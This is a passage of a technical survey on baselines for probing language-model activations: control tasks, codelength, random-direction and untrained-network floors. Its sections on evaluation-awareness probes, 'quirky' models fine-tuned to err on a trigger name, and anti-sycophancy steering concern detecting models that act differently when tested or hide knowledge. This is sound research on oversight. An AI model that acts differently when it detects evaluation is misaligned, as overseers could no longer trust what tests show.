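H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before anyone sees the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but any probe gives an upper limit on it, because no probe can leave less uncertainty than the best possible one. Subtracting the uncertainty a probe leaves from H(T) therefore gives a lower limit on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter limit, so on this view a researcher should always use the most accurate probe, however large, and it doesn't matter whether the probe "learned the task" or the activations "encode" it.

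By the same mathematics, a network's activations cannot contain more information about the tags than the sentence does, because the network computes them from the sentence. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would then measure a fact about English and nothing about the network. They conclude that future work should study how easily a probe can extract a property, but they do not offer a measure of ease.

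Whether to limit the probe thus depends on the question a researcher wants to answer. Limiting it only worsens her estimate if she is measuring how much information the activations contain. But if she wants to know what a simple probe can read from them, the limit is part of her claim, and a control task shows how much memorising that limit still allows.

### Can only the probe learn the control task?

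Hewitt and Liang state that, by construction, only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this premise on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They reasoned that if the premise were true, control accuracy should be about the same on any activations, including those of a GPT-2 with random weights.

They compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. Instead, they place a sequence of learned vectors before the text and read the tag from GPT-2's next-token prediction, without changing GPT-2's weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

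| Method | Trained, real | Trained, control | Random, real | Random, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural-network probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when Li and colleagues randomised the weights, so the premise is false as they read it. A narrower version still holds, because the control labels were drawn after GPT-2 was trained. GPT-2 cannot have learned which label belongs to which word, so the probe must learn this during fitting. However, recognising the word depends on the activations, as Hewitt and Liang note when they describe what a probe must do to solve the task.

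In their own experiment, the untrained network had a higher control accuracy than ELMo, the opposite of what happened with GPT-2. This is probably because they kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the recurrent layers, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters. Either way, a control score from one network can't serve as the floor for another, so a researcher has to rerun the control on every set of activations she probes.

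Selectivity can also mislead, as the GPT-2 results show. On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.80, which would suggest that it memorises most. But on the random model it learned almost nothing, and its selectivity there is the highest of the three, at 5.48. Label frequencies explain this. Always guessing the most common label scores 12.58 on the real task but only 6.58 on the control task, so there is a 6-point difference even when a method learns nothing else. Drawing control labels at their real frequencies reduces this problem, and reporting the majority-class accuracy of both tasks would reveal it.

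### Description length as an alternative

Accuracy measures how often the trained probe is right, but not how much training it needed. Voita and Titov capture both in one number. They imagine two people who both have the activations, but only one of them, the sender, has the labels. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible and can use a probe to shorten the message. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1.

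The receiver needs the same probe to decode the message. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, the sender and receiver build the probe together.

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, which costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, for each of them.
2. Both people fit the same probe to these labels.
3. The sender uses the probe to transmit the labels up to the 0.2% mark, and both refit it to everything sent so far.
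4. They continue in the same way, roughly doubling the amount each time, until the receiver has all the labels.

The codelength is the total number of bits used to encode the labels. If a probe can learn a general rule from a few examples, most of the later labels take few bits. Random word labels continue to need many bits for longer, because the labels of familiar words don't help the probe predict the label of a new one.

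Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The codelengths below are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Codelength, real | Codelength, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, the accuracies differ by only 5.6 points, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits to encode as the real tags. On layer 0, selectivity is −2.6, yet the real tags still have the shorter code. The probe eventually memorises the random labels, but it needs far more data to do so.

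A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights instead of building the probe up in stages. It gave similar results on layer 1, with 85 thousand bits for the real tags and 470 thousand for the control labels. Voita and Titov also varied the probe's depth and width over ten settings and found that codelength, unlike accuracy, was stable. A researcher using codelength therefore doesn't have to find a selective probe first to see a difference between the real tags and the control labels.

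A researcher who uses codelength still needs a floor. A codelength of 96 thousand bits means little on its own, and codelength grows with the size of the data set, so Voita and Titov compare it with the codelength for the control task. A short code also doesn't show that the network used context, since the real tags compress well even on layer 0, which has no context. Selectivity and codelength can also rank layers differently. Layer 2 has higher selectivity than layer 1, 7.9 against 5.6, but the real tags have a shorter code on layer 1.

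### Positions in place of words

A control task needs units that recur in both the training and test data, as words do but whole sentences rarely do. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for part-of-speech tagging in six languages. They could not build one for classifying news articles by topic, and they saw no obvious way to extend the method to names of people and places, which can be several words long. For both of these tasks, they compared their probes with untrained networks instead.

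Even with words, the ceiling on control accuracy varies by language. IsiXhosa, one of the six languages, builds long words out of many parts, so its test sets are likely to contain more new words than English ones of the same size. This lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity even if the network is no different.

Control tasks can use recurring units other than words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used positions in a text. They studied two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that write out their reasoning before they answer. For each token of the reasoning, they copied the activations into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. They then fitted a separate linear probe for each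 of 25 sets of questions to predict this label.

Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a token's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran two controls to test for this. The origin control follows Hewitt and Liang, with positions as the types, so all activations at a position get the same random label. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, so every position keeps its own success rate. The table gives the average AUROC over the 25 sets, with selectivity as the difference in AUROC.

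| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, within position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The two floors differ because the origin control measures how well a probe can identify positions, while the within-position control measures how much that helps with the real labels. Suppose there are only two positions, equally common, and activations recover the answer 80% of the time at one and 20% at the other. A probe that detects only the position has an AUROC of 0.80 on the within-position control, since position predicts the label imperfectly. If the origin control gives the two positions opposite labels, the same probe scores 1.00. The within-position floor is the better match for the worry about early and late tokens, and it is close to chance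 for both models.

Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but not always convincingly. For Qwen on a set of causal judgement questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.524 and its selectivity was 0.042, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.053 across the five parts of the data.

The within-position shuffle also mixes labels from different questions, so it does not control for question difficulty. If most activations recover the answer on easy questions and few do on hard ones, a probe could score well by judging how easy a question is. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept each question on one side of the split, so the probe could not remember which questions were easy, but it might still recognise signs of difficulty in new ones. The shuffled labels are unrelated to difficulty, so the control probe cannot benefit from these signs, and any advantage they give the real probe counts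 as selectivity. Computing the AUROC separately within each question would remove that advantage.

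## Random directions as a floor

In a random-direction control, the researcher replaces the probe's learned weights with a random vector and scores the results against the real labels. Unlike shuffling labels or building a control task, this doesn't require fitting a new probe. If many random vectors separate the two classes about as well as the probe does, the probe's direction is not distinctive.

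### Three controls with one name

Researchers use "random direction", "random probe" and "random projection" loosely, for procedures that test different claims.

| Control | Procedure | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random scoring | Score the activations along a random vector, with no training | The learned direction separates the classes better than an arbitrary one |
| Random projection | Compress each activation vector to a few random combinations of its numbers, then fit a probe to those | A probe needs particular dimensions, and a random few would miss the property |
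| Random removal | Delete a random direction from the activations and compare the damage with deleting the learned one | The property, or the network's behaviour, depends on the learned direction in particular |

Only random scoring gives a floor in the usual sense. A random projection keeps real signal, because each random combination includes part of any difference between the classes, and the fitted probe adds these parts together.

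*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses "random probes" to mean probes trained on random numbers instead of activations. These probes can learn only how common each label is, so the procedure is closer to shuffling labels than to scoring along a random direction.

### Why the average is 0.5

Reversing a vector reverses the ranking it gives. If v ranks the positive example higher in 70% of positive–negative pairs, −v does so in 30%. In general, counting ties as one half,

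AUROC(v) + AUROC(−v) = 1

The usual way to draw a random direction is to sample each component from a standard normal distribution and divide the vector by its length. This makes v and −v equally likely, so the average AUROC over all draws is exactly 0.5, however far apart the two classes are. An average near 0.5 is therefore no evidence about the activations, and the useful information is in how much the AUROC varies between draws.

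*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) compares random directions with a probe for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a language model distinguishes a test from real use. On 120 held-out items, the probe's AUROC at its best layer was 0.8136. Ten random directions at the same layer averaged 0.4764 ± 0.1023. If 0.1023 is the standard deviation across directions, the average is within sampling error of 0.5, and a random direction that scored 0.65 on these items would not be unusual.

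### How wide the spread is

A simple model shows what determines the spread. Suppose the activations of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, and the two classes have the same covariance matrix S but means that differ by a vector δ. S describes how the activations vary within a class, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total within-class variance.

1. Draw a vector g whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. Its length does not matter, because rescaling the scores leaves their ranking unchanged.
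2. Along g, the class averages differ by g · δ. Over random draws, this has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation |δ|, so it equals z|δ|, where z is a standard normal number.
3. Within each class, the scores have a variance of gᵀSg. This averages trace S over random draws, and it stays close to that value if many dimensions share the variance.
4. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the separation between the classes, which is approximately z|δ| / √(trace S).
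5. To find the AUROC, compare one random positive score with one random negative score. Their difference has twice the variance of a single score, so AUROC = Φ(separation / √2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t.

The spread thus depends on one ratio, r = |δ|² / trace S, the squared distance between the classes divided by the variance within them. The table gives the AUROC for three values of r. For the best of 100 draws, it uses z = 2.5, a typical maximum. The last column gives the average AUROC when the researcher may reverse any direction that scores below 0.5.

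| r | 95th percentile | Best of 100 draws | Average with reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

These figures are for an unlimited test set. With 100 test examples per class, sampling noise alone gives an uninformative direction's score a standard deviation of about 0.04.

The activations can contain a lot of information even when the spread is narrow. Suppose all 4,096 dimensions have the same variance and r is only 0.001. Then 95% of random directions have an AUROC below 0.52, but the separation along the best direction is √(4,096 × 0.001), or about 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. In a space this large, a probe can easily beat random directions even when the classes differ very little relative to the total variance.

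The same model shows how much signal a random projection keeps. With k random combinations, equal variances and plenty of training data, a probe can reach a separation of about √(k × r). For r = 0.01 and k = 100, the separation is 1 and the AUROC is 0.76. Using 0.76 as the floor would subtract real signal from the result.

In the invented example, the researcher draws 1,000 random directions at her chosen layer and scores each on the 200 test statements, answering "yes" when a statement is above the median training score. The accuracies average 0.50, one in twenty is 0.59 or higher, and the best is 0.68. Her probe scores 0.71, which is higher than all of them. But her text classifier's 0.64 is also higher than about 99% of them, so a direction that tracked only wording would pass this control too.

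### When the approximation fails

Step 3 of the derivation fails when a few dimensions hold most of the variance. The ratio (trace S)² / trace(S²) can be used to check for this, since it acts as an effective number of dimensions. It equals the actual number if all dimensions have the same variance and are uncorrelated, and 1 if a single axis holds all the variance. When the ratio is 200, gᵀSg typically differs from its average by about 10%.

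The estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose one axis holds all the within-class variance and δ is at right angles to it. Some random vectors are also nearly at right angles to that axis, so projections onto them contain almost none of the noise. With r = 0.01, the 95th percentile is then 0.67 instead of 0.55. If δ instead lies along the noisy axis, every direction picks up the difference and the noise in the same proportion. With r = 0.20, every direction then scores either 0.62 or 0.38, and the 95th percentile is 0.62 instead of 0.70.

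Language models often have a few dimensions with far more variance than the rest, so drawing random directions and counting is safer than relying on the formula. Each draw requires only one multiplication per example. Ten draws are enough to notice a wide spread but too few to estimate the 95th percentile.

A researcher also needs the spread to compare this control with shuffled labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) runs both and finds that they differ more in spread than in average, so it divides each margin by the spread of its own control. For example, if both controls average 0.50, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of 0.20 over each. If the standard deviation is 0.04 for shuffled labels and 0.12 for random directions, that margin is 5 standard deviations for the first control and about 1.7 for the second.

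### Random probes and contrast-consistent search

Random directions can score surprisingly well, as a dispute over contrast-consistent search (CCS) showed. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, introduced CCS as a way to find a direction for truth without labels. For each yes/no question, CCS takes the activations for two versions of the text, one answered "Yes" and one "No". It searches for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities adding up to one, with a penalty for assigning 0.5 to both.

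This search does not determine which end of the direction corresponds to "true", so the researcher may flip all the predictions during evaluation if their accuracy is below 50%. This uses one bit of information from the test labels.

In 2023, Fabien Roger reanalysed CCS in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He scored the random vectors from which CCS starts its search, without training them. He used two models, GPT-J and UnifiedQA (which was trained specifically for question answering), and only data sets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easier data sets, the random probes averaged 75% accuracy. Roger concluded that comparing CCS with 50% accuracy is misleading and that future work should use random probes as the baseline.

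The swap explains only part of this score. In the Gaussian model, the average accuracy with swapping is ½ + arctan(√r / 2) / π for two equal classes and a cut-off midway between them. An average of 75% needs r = 4, so the squared distance between the classes would have to be four times the total variance within them. A likely reason for such a large distance is that CCS compares two versions of the same question, which cancels much of the variation unrelated to the answer.

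Burns agreed that researchers should report the random baseline, but he disputed Roger's description of CCS as better than random "not by a huge margin". Going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. He also doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and data sets, and recalled one narrow setting where they had performed close to chance.

The random baseline reduces CCS's margin from 45 points to 20, which is still a large gain because only 25 points were available above that baseline. The 25 points removed from the margin come from how far apart the activations already were, not from the search for consistent answers.

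Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a random baseline that does not use the test labels. They had fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They drew 10 million random probes, fixed the sign of each one on Alice's easy questions and scored it on Bob's hard ones, so a probe could score below 0.5. They still describe reasonably discriminative random directions as "somewhat common".

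### Evaluation-awareness probes

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair presented the same task, once as coming from a real user and once as coming from an evaluator. They used the direction to separate 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, from 100 real user requests. Its AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in each of six open-weight models. Random directions, drawn with ten seeds, stayed near 0.5 at every layer, with little spread.

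This result is compatible with Roger's. Heidari and colleagues did not reverse low-scoring directions, so symmetry alone would keep their average score near 0.5. The narrow spread is more informative than the average, because it means that the distance between these two sets of prompts is small compared with the variance within them.

The control supports the claim that the learned direction does better than an arbitrary one. This is weaker than Heidari and colleagues' conclusion that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness. Benchmark prompts and user requests also differ in topic and style, and neither random directions nor shuffled labels can rule out such confounds.

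The study also shows why researchers should fix a direction's sign in advance. For one model, Nemotron3-49B, averaging the score over all prompt tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle and late layers. Reversing the direction would raise this to about 0.7. A researcher who can choose the better sign for the learned direction has to do the same for the random ones, which raises their average AUROC above 0.5.

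The comparison with random directions matters more for another of the study's results. Heidari and colleagues tested whether the probe's score for a prompt predicts how strongly the model's output shows awareness of being tested, as rated by a second language model. The highest rank correlation at any layer was 0.188 for Qwen3-32B and 0.159 for Olmo3-7B, against 0.134 and 0.124 for the strongest random directions. For the other four models, the learned direction did worse than the strongest random direction. Compared only with zero, a correlation of 0.15 on 1,000 prompts might look like a weak but real effect.

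### Random directions that resemble the learned one

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) measured an average angle of 88.7° between random low-dimensional subspaces of a space with about 4,000 dimensions. An ordinary random-direction control therefore compares the learned direction only with vectors that are nearly perpendicular to it.

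A stricter control favors directions along which the activations vary most. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) probes for conflicts between a model's memory and the text in its prompt. At two layers, its AUROC was high and exceeded the range from shuffled labels but fell inside the range from random directions, so the study does not count these layers as signal. When it drew directions using the covariance of the activations under test, the ranges widened to 0.66–0.94 (apparently their upper limits at different layers), and no layer was significant after correction for testing many layers.

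This stricter control can be too strict if the covariance comes from both classes together, because it then includes the difference between them. Some of the "random" directions will point partly along δ, so the control will contain some of the signal it is meant to exclude.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this overlap for activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Their vector was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They built it by averaging the difference in activations between the two examples in each of 128 pairs. They compared it with 320 directions from each of three families.

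- Isotropic directions are ordinary random vectors, with every direction equally likely.
- Principal-component directions are random combinations of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised directions come from the same 128 differences, but each difference is reversed with probability one half before averaging. This is the same as swapping the labels within a pair at random.

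Every vector was scaled to have about the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated prompts, so that no direction would shift the behaviour score more just because it disturbed the model more overall. The real vector shifted the score by 4.232. The cosine in the table measures each vector's alignment with the real vector.

| Family | Standard deviation of cosine | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effect | Draws beating the real vector |
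|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.349 | 0 of 320 |
| Principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.841 | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.115 | 4 of 320 |

The real vector's average effect passed the study's threshold against the first two families but narrowly missed it against sign-randomised directions. All four draws with larger effects than the real vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were near-copies of it.

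It may seem odd that random signs leave so much alignment, since they make the average vector zero. The reason is that only the vector's length shrinks. Suppose all 128 differences were the same vector d. Any sum with random signs would then be a multiple of d, and after rescaling it would equal the real direction or its exact reverse (unless the signs cancelled completely). In general, with dᵢ for the difference in pair i and u for the real direction scaled to length 1, Luo and colleagues derive

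standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. A measures how much of a typical difference lies along the average direction. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more of them does not reduce the overlap. For the vector in the table, A was 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Over 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the standard deviation ranged from 0.440 to 0.921 in simulations.

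Luo and colleagues stress that the test with random signs is still valid despite this overlap, because its validity depends on the labels being exchangeable within pairs. But failing the test is weak evidence against the real vector when many of the comparison vectors are close to it. They recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines with the result, which requires no further model runs.

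The isotropic comparison has the opposite weakness. Beating isotropic directions does not show that the exact direction matters, because directions with a cosine near 0.30 to the real vector already had 73% of its effect, well above the isotropic 95th percentile. The isotropic floor was also above zero, at 26.5% of the real effect, because the symmetry that fixes the average AUROC at 0.5 does not apply to a model's response to steering. Luo and colleagues measured these effects for one behaviour at one layer of one model, and added the alignment analysis after seeing the main results.

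The same overlap affects probes whose direction is the difference between two class averages. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that shuffling labels within pairs leaves part of the true direction in every layer, with a random sign. It also notes that picking the best of 17 layers raises a random direction's average AUROC to 0.71.

### Removing a random direction

To remove a direction u of length 1 from an activation vector x, a researcher subtracts the part of x that lies along it:

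x′ = x − (x · u)u

After deleting a direction from a network's activations, a researcher can fit a new probe to the altered activations, or pass them to the rest of the network and see whether its behaviour changes. She needs a control in both cases, because deleting any direction destroys some information.

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, fitted new probes to 636 sentences scored from −5 (despair and self-blame) to 5 (compassion and peace). A linear probe on activations from one embedding model, BGE, predicted the scores with an R² of 0.791. Removing the probe's direction lowered this to 0.499, while removing a direction learned from permuted scores left it at 0.789.

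Removing a random direction deletes much less variance than removing a learned one, so the comparison is uneven. Across the five models in the study, the learned directions held between 1.6% and 4.8% of the total variance, and random directions held between 0.05% and 0.26% on average. A random direction in a d-dimensional space holds an average share of 1/d, which is very small when d is large. Zhao's permuted-score directions held more than random ones but much less than the learned ones. A fairer control would remove a direction that is unrelated to the scores but holds about as much variance as the learned one.

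*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested how removing a property affects the network's behaviour. The method fits a probe for the property, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats this until new probes do no better than guessing the majority class. It then compares the network's performance after this removal with its performance after removing the same number of random directions. If removing the learned directions lowers performance more, the researcher concludes that the network was using the property.

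In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues tested this reasoning on a task with a known answer. Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another after a noun phrase changes, as "I own an animal" follows from "I own a dog". In their data set, the answer depends only on whether the new phrase is more general, more specific or unrelated, and on whether the context reverses the inference, as "not" does. Removing information about both properties should therefore ruin the models' performance.

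Removing a few random directions had no effect on accuracy, so almost any drop from removing the learned directions would have exceeded that floor. But removing them barely changed accuracy either. These are the results, in per cent, for a RoBERTa model with extra training on this kind of inference.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy, before and after | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
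| Relation between the phrases | 80.6, 40.2 | 79.8, 79.9 |
| Effect of the context | 87.7, 41.4 | 79.8, 79.7 |
| Both together | 64.5, 20.5 | 79.8, 80.1 |
| The correct answer itself | 78.1, 40.6 | 79.8, 78.2 |

Amnesic probing would imply that the model uses neither property, nor even the answer it gives. Rozanova and colleagues reject this conclusion, suggesting that the activations hold the information redundantly and that the method removes too few dimensions to matter. Removal does sometimes work, since one other model lost 16.5 points when they removed the correct answer.

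Roger's reanalysis of CCS shows how such redundancy can arise, and why a good probe direction need not be the one whose removal does the most damage. On UnifiedQA, removing the CCS direction lowered the accuracy of a newly trained CCS probe only from 92% to 91%, and he found at least 20 perpendicular directions that did nearly as well. Removing the difference between the two class averages instead lowered accuracy to about 50%. In his simple example, every positive example is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every negative one is at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate classifies the examples perfectly, so deleting one does no harm, but deleting the direction (1, 1, …, 1) makes the two classes identical.

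Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse operation, keeping only the chosen directions and deleting the rest. When they kept random directions instead, as few as three sometimes preserved the model's full accuracy and sometimes gave far lower accuracy, so a single draw could make a property look irrelevant by luck. They recommend using several random selections with the same number of dimensions as the chosen set.

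Random removal can be a hard control to beat. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three ways of removing information. In two of its three cases, random removal damaged the main task more than the repeated-probe method did. This did not happen with the other two methods, which remove the target information more precisely. The number of deleted directions probably matters, since a control matched to a long series of probes deletes much more than one matched to a single direction. Researchers should therefore report how many directions they removed and how much variance those directions held, for both learned and random directions.

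## Floors from untrained networks and from the input text

Controls with shuffled labels and random directions can't show whether the invented probe's accuracy of 0.71 depends on the network's training, or whether the input text alone could explain it. The same kind of probe reached 0.60 on an untrained copy of the network, and a classifier that used only the text reached 0.64.

### Why untrained networks score well

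To run an untrained-network control, a researcher builds a network with the same architecture as the trained one and fresh random weights. She runs the same texts through it, fits the same kind of probe to its activations and repeats any search over layers.

The control can score well because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. An untrained language model starts by giving every word its own random vector. Random vectors with hundreds of numbers are almost perpendicular to one another, so a linear probe can tell many words apart. If the researcher averages these vectors over a text of n words, the probe's output (apart from its offset) is

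w · x = (1/n) × Σ w · v(wordᵢ)

where v(word) is the random vector for that word. Each occurrence of a word therefore adds the same amount to the sum, and the probe works much like a classifier based on word counts. It can learn that "superb" suggests a favourable film review and "dull" an unfavourable one. Later layers mix the vectors of different words, but much of this information survives the mixing.

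When the task is to label single words, the probe can memorise each word's usual label. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that untrained recurrent networks did very well on syntax tasks, but that this effect disappeared with less probe training data. This fits the memorisation explanation, because a smaller training set contains fewer of the words in the test set. A trained network can give similar vectors to words with similar uses, which lets a probe apply what it learned about one word to another. The floor from an untrained network therefore depends on the number of examples used to train the probe, and a researcher should use the same number for the trained and untrained networks.

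### A test against many random networks

The random BERT described earlier, whose activations predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, is an example of this effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a significance test for such cases.

1. Fit the probe to the trained network and record its score.
2. Draw new random weights for the same architecture, refit the probe and record that score. Do this B times.
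3. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

The paper applied the test to BERT, using 100 random networks and 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the trained network did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The later layers showed a rising trend relative to the random networks.

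The test shows that these accuracies are no evidence of anything BERT learned. BERT may still represent sentiment, because the probes used activations averaged over each sentence and had only 900 training sentences per fit, and word cues can account for much of a probe's accuracy in that setting.

On part-of-speech tagging with 500 sentences, only the middle layers of the trained BERT were significantly better than the random networks, and their margin over those networks was much smaller than their margin over the majority class. The paper attributes this to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, because much of the information in them survives random layers. It recommends reporting the trained network's gain over the random ones.

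All the networks processed the same sentences, so the p-value compares the trained network with other possible random weights. It doesn't measure how much the gap would change with a new sample of sentences.

### Randomising only part of the network

Full randomisation replaces every weight, including the token embeddings. A trained network can then score above the floor just because its embeddings are better, even if its later layers add nothing. To test the later layers, a researcher can keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers above them.

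*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared trained and random versions of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using probes that predicted latitude and longitude from a data set of place names around the world. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference had a Z-score of about 25. The random networks' scores must have varied very little for such a modest gain in R² to produce so large a Z-score.

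A probe could already get a large part of the trained network's R² from the embeddings, before any layer had combined the parts of a name. Comparing that R² with 0 would hide this and make it seem that the network had built a map of the world. The same concern applies to Hewitt and Liang's untrained version of ELMo, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors.

The paper also suggests randomising a single block of layers, using a partly trained copy of the network, or applying a random rotation to the activations. The last of these is no use as a control for an ordinary linear probe that the researcher refits afterwards. If R is the rotation, then

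(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

so rotating the weights along with the activations gives exactly the same predictions. A penalty on the length of w does not change this, because rotation preserves length. If she keeps the old weights instead, she is scoring the original activations along a randomly rotated direction, which is the random-direction control again.

### When the test set hides the gap

An untrained network can score almost as well as a trained one because the test is too easy. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examines 17 data sets that researchers use to probe for grammar and meaning. The probe receives the activations for one or two words or phrases and predicts a label.

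Ray Choudhury and Kalra measured how many test items a probe could label correctly just by recalling the same item from the training set. They then removed those items and scored trained and untrained networks on the rest. The table gives results, in per cent, for BERT and a probe with one hidden layer. The scores on all items are calculated from the percentage falls in accuracy that they report.

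| Task | Items solvable by recall | Trained, all items | Untrained, all items | Trained, rest | Untrained, rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1 | 97.1 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 48.8 |
| Type of name (CoNLL-2003) | 86.9 | 96.9 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 57.3 |
| Whether two words have a dependency link (Penn Treebank) | 68.0 | 90.1 | 82.2 | 86.7 | 80.1 |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3.4 | 65.5 | 26.1 | 65.0 | 26.0 |

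Removing the memorisable items raised the margin for parts of speech from about 14 points to 35, and the margin for names from about 12 to 29. On 11 of the 17 data sets, the untrained network lost more accuracy than the trained one. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that repeated items largely explain why earlier studies found such small gaps between the two, and that measures such as codelength might not be needed to show the difference.

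Part of the wider margin comes from the filter itself, which keeps only items on which recall fails, so a probe that relies on recall must do badly on them. For parts of speech, the filter leaves only about 1,600 of 56,684 test items, and these are unusual by design. The filtered score shows whether a probe can do something other than recall labels, but it is a poor estimate of the margin on ordinary text. Researchers should report both filtered and unfiltered results.

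On dependency links, the margin is only about 7 points after filtering, and it nearly disappears with a linear probe. On RoBERTa, the linear probe scored 63.9% with trained weights and 64.2% with random ones. This is probably because the study averaged the two words' vectors to make the probe's input. A linear probe's output for that average is the average of its outputs for the two words, so it can't test whether they belong together. When the probe can't express the property, a tie between the trained and untrained networks is weak evidence about either one.

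### Floor, ceiling and headroom

An untrained network is also an indirect way to measure how well the words predict the label, because the probe gets only the vectors that the network computes from them with random weights. In the invented example, the classifier with direct access to the text scored 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the probe on the untrained network.

Garg turns this direct comparison into a general method. A researcher first declares three things.

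- T is the target that the probe predicts.
- I is the full input that the network receives.
- O is restricted information, a simpler set of features that she can compute from I.

The restricted-input floor is the best score that any predictor can reach from O, and the ceiling is the best score that any predictor can reach from I. For a numerical target with R² as the score, these are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

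ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T among cases with the same restricted information, and E averages it over all cases. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. Because the network computes its activations from I, no probe on them can score above the ceiling, except through sampling noise. A probe can easily score below the floor, but such a score is not evidence that the activations contain more information about T than O does.

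Garg then measures how much of the headroom the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when the probe only matches the floor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. In the invented example, with the text classifier as the floor and a ceiling of 1, U is 0.07/0.36, or about 0.19. If ambiguous statements limited the best possible accuracy to 0.90, U would be 0.07/0.26, or about 0.27.

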